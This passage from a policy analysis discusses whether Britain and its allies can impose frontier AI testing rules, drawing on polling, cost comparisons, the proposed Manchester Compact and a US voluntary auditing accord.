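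Ministers changed their language. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority". Burnham admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give the AI minister a seat in Cabinet, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico analysis. He said the subject's importance had changed almost unimaginably in his four months in office.

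Elsewhere, Canada proposed a global safety board, South Korea set up a task force on superintelligence, and Japan took part in international talks on AI security. The European Commission sent formal demands to developers, which it could do only because the EU had kept its rules for general-purpose models. By early December, none of the other four governments had proposed a new law requiring frontier developers to test their models before release.

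### What the year added to the cost argument

The cost estimates made in 2025 covered companies' expected compliance costs but largely left out what governments would spend on protection. On 27 November 2026, an attack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which took its online services down as a precaution. Burnham told the Commons committee chairs that the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026).

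The British Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That is more than the European Commission expected companies to save from its entire proposal to delay and simplify the AI Act. The comparison is loose, because Britain would need cyber defences even with a strict safety law. There is also no evidence that such a law would have prevented the attack on the department. But an estimate that counts only the cost of rules will always make having fewer of them look better.

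Experience in the EU also counts against the cost claim, at least for frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft adapted to the AI Act instead of leaving. But enforcement has only just begun, and the claim is still untested for hiring software and medical devices because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

### What voters said

Polls from before the incidents already showed public support for safety rules. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns on AI risks. TIME reported that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. The law in the first question is almost exactly a safety-first policy. But a campaign group commissioned the poll, and people readily approve of safety when a question mentions no drawbacks.

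In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran a more neutral survey, asking 3,513 UK residents what would make them more comfortable with AI. Of these, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. This fits the argument that rules build trust, although people can feel more comfortable with AI without using it more.

Europeans and Canadians gave similar answers. In a European Commission survey of about 26,000 people in spring 2024, 84% agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. More than 60% also viewed AI and robots at work positively, so many wanted both the technology and the rules. In August 2025 the pollster Leger found that 85% of about 1,500 Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI tools. Neither survey asked about testing frontier models, and both are poor guides to opinion in Japan or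 South Korea.

These answers don't show whether voters would accept trade-offs for safety. Pollsters could test this better by asking whether people would still want compulsory testing if it delayed new models in their country by three months. Election results don't show it either. Labour won in 2024 while promising a law on frontier AI, but AI was a minor part of its campaign.

The weaker claim, that voters care more about other things, is therefore still plausible. Writing in July about Burnham's choices on AI, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argued that supporting areas of British excellence was compatible with "delivering for local communities", evidently expecting some ministers to see a conflict. But if voters care little about AI policy, ministers are fairly free to choose either course, and public opinion does not make safety rules untenable.

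### How common rules would change a developer's choice

An international agreement could keep developers from leaving a country because it requires tests. Suppose the tests cost a developer £60 million a year, and the developer earns £40 million a year in profit from British customers. If only Britain requires the tests, the developer does better by leaving. If ten countries with equally profitable markets require tests and accept the same set, the developer would lose £400 million in profit by leaving and save only £60 million, so it stays.

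Such an agreement would work only if the countries accepted each other's test results, because ten separate sets of tests could cost ten times as much. The members would need enough customers between them, but not every government would have to join. An agreement without the United States could therefore still influence American developers, provided the US government did not punish the member countries or forbid the developers to cooperate.

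### The plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham took up this approach in September 2026. In his first speech to the United Nations, he promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. The G20 brings together the world's largest economies, including the United States and China. A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control the technology (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

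On 30 November he named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact. It would rest on the four principles he gave MPs that day.

| Part of the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Summit | Due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 |
| Four principles | A British proposal for discussion |
| Technical standards | AISI to publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami later in December |
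| Support from other governments | None had publicly committed to the Compact |
| Support from developers | Burnham had spoken to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to speak to OpenAI's |
| Enforcement | Not specified |

The summit dates come from the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Britain has set the dates and location but has not yet settled what leaders will sign.

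Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did after the 2008 financial crisis, when Brown used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation. Politico's analysis, as Enikos summarises it, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, divisions inside the British government and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because the crisis had already damaged the American economy and given the American government its own reason to want tighter rules.

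G20 members agreed a text on AI, mostly about growth, about three weeks before Burnham's speech. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued under the American presidency on 2 September, opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Its objectives are voluntary and include apprenticeships and training programmes. G20 members could agree on it several weeks after the first incidents partly because it required so little of them, much less than independent checks on developers would.

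### American movement towards outside checks

The American position is less fixed than Trump's speech implied. In late September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). Days later the leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

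On 3 December, Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. One is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

Burnham's principle of independent verification also relies on outside experts. If American companies accept auditors at home, they will find it harder to argue that similar checks would drive them out of Britain. The remaining disagreement would be over who appoints the auditors, who sees their findings and what happens when a company ignores those findings. The American accord is not binding, so it lets the companies decide what happens when they ignore the findings.

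### Why most allies still have not bound developers

The strongest counterargument is that most governments still refuse to regulate frontier developers unilaterally. In Britain, the clearest example, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a new law within a week of Burnham's announcement for fear of losing access to models. Canada wants an international board, and Japan declined to sign even a voluntary declaration in November. If governments would not act after a summer of incidents, with polls showing support for regulation, the constraint must be real, however they now talk about safety.

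The Manchester plan can also be read as evidence for this view. Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before more national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An agreement in Manchester would not bind any company without new national laws. The summit is a year away and the government has no timetable for an AI bill, so Britain may not impose any new testing duty on developers before 2028. Burnham conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

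The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted Britain to pursue an international convention and domestic legislation at the same time, and began collecting evidence on how Britain could secure the convention in 2027. A British law giving AISI access to models could also serve as a template for other countries. The government would answer that a developer could react badly to the law before any other country copied it.

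Governments may decline to act out of fear or preference, however, so their inaction does not show that acting is impossible. Britain has never introduced a frontier bill, so no developer has had to decide whether to leave because of one. Ministers have also given reasons unrelated to American pressure. At Labour's 2026 party conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, since copyright owners usually enforce their rights by suing. Narayan's argument also does not address the main problem, which is that British hospitals and banks use models trained abroad.

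The EU is the main counterexample to the claim that no ally can sustain binding rules. It kept its legal obligations on American developers despite tariff threats and a formal American request to pause the AI Act. But its market gives it leverage that Britain, Canada and Japan each lack, so its experience does not show that any of them could do the same alone. The EU also has not yet fined an American developer under the Act. The AI Office's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a much harder test, because the companies and the US government would have to decide how to respond.
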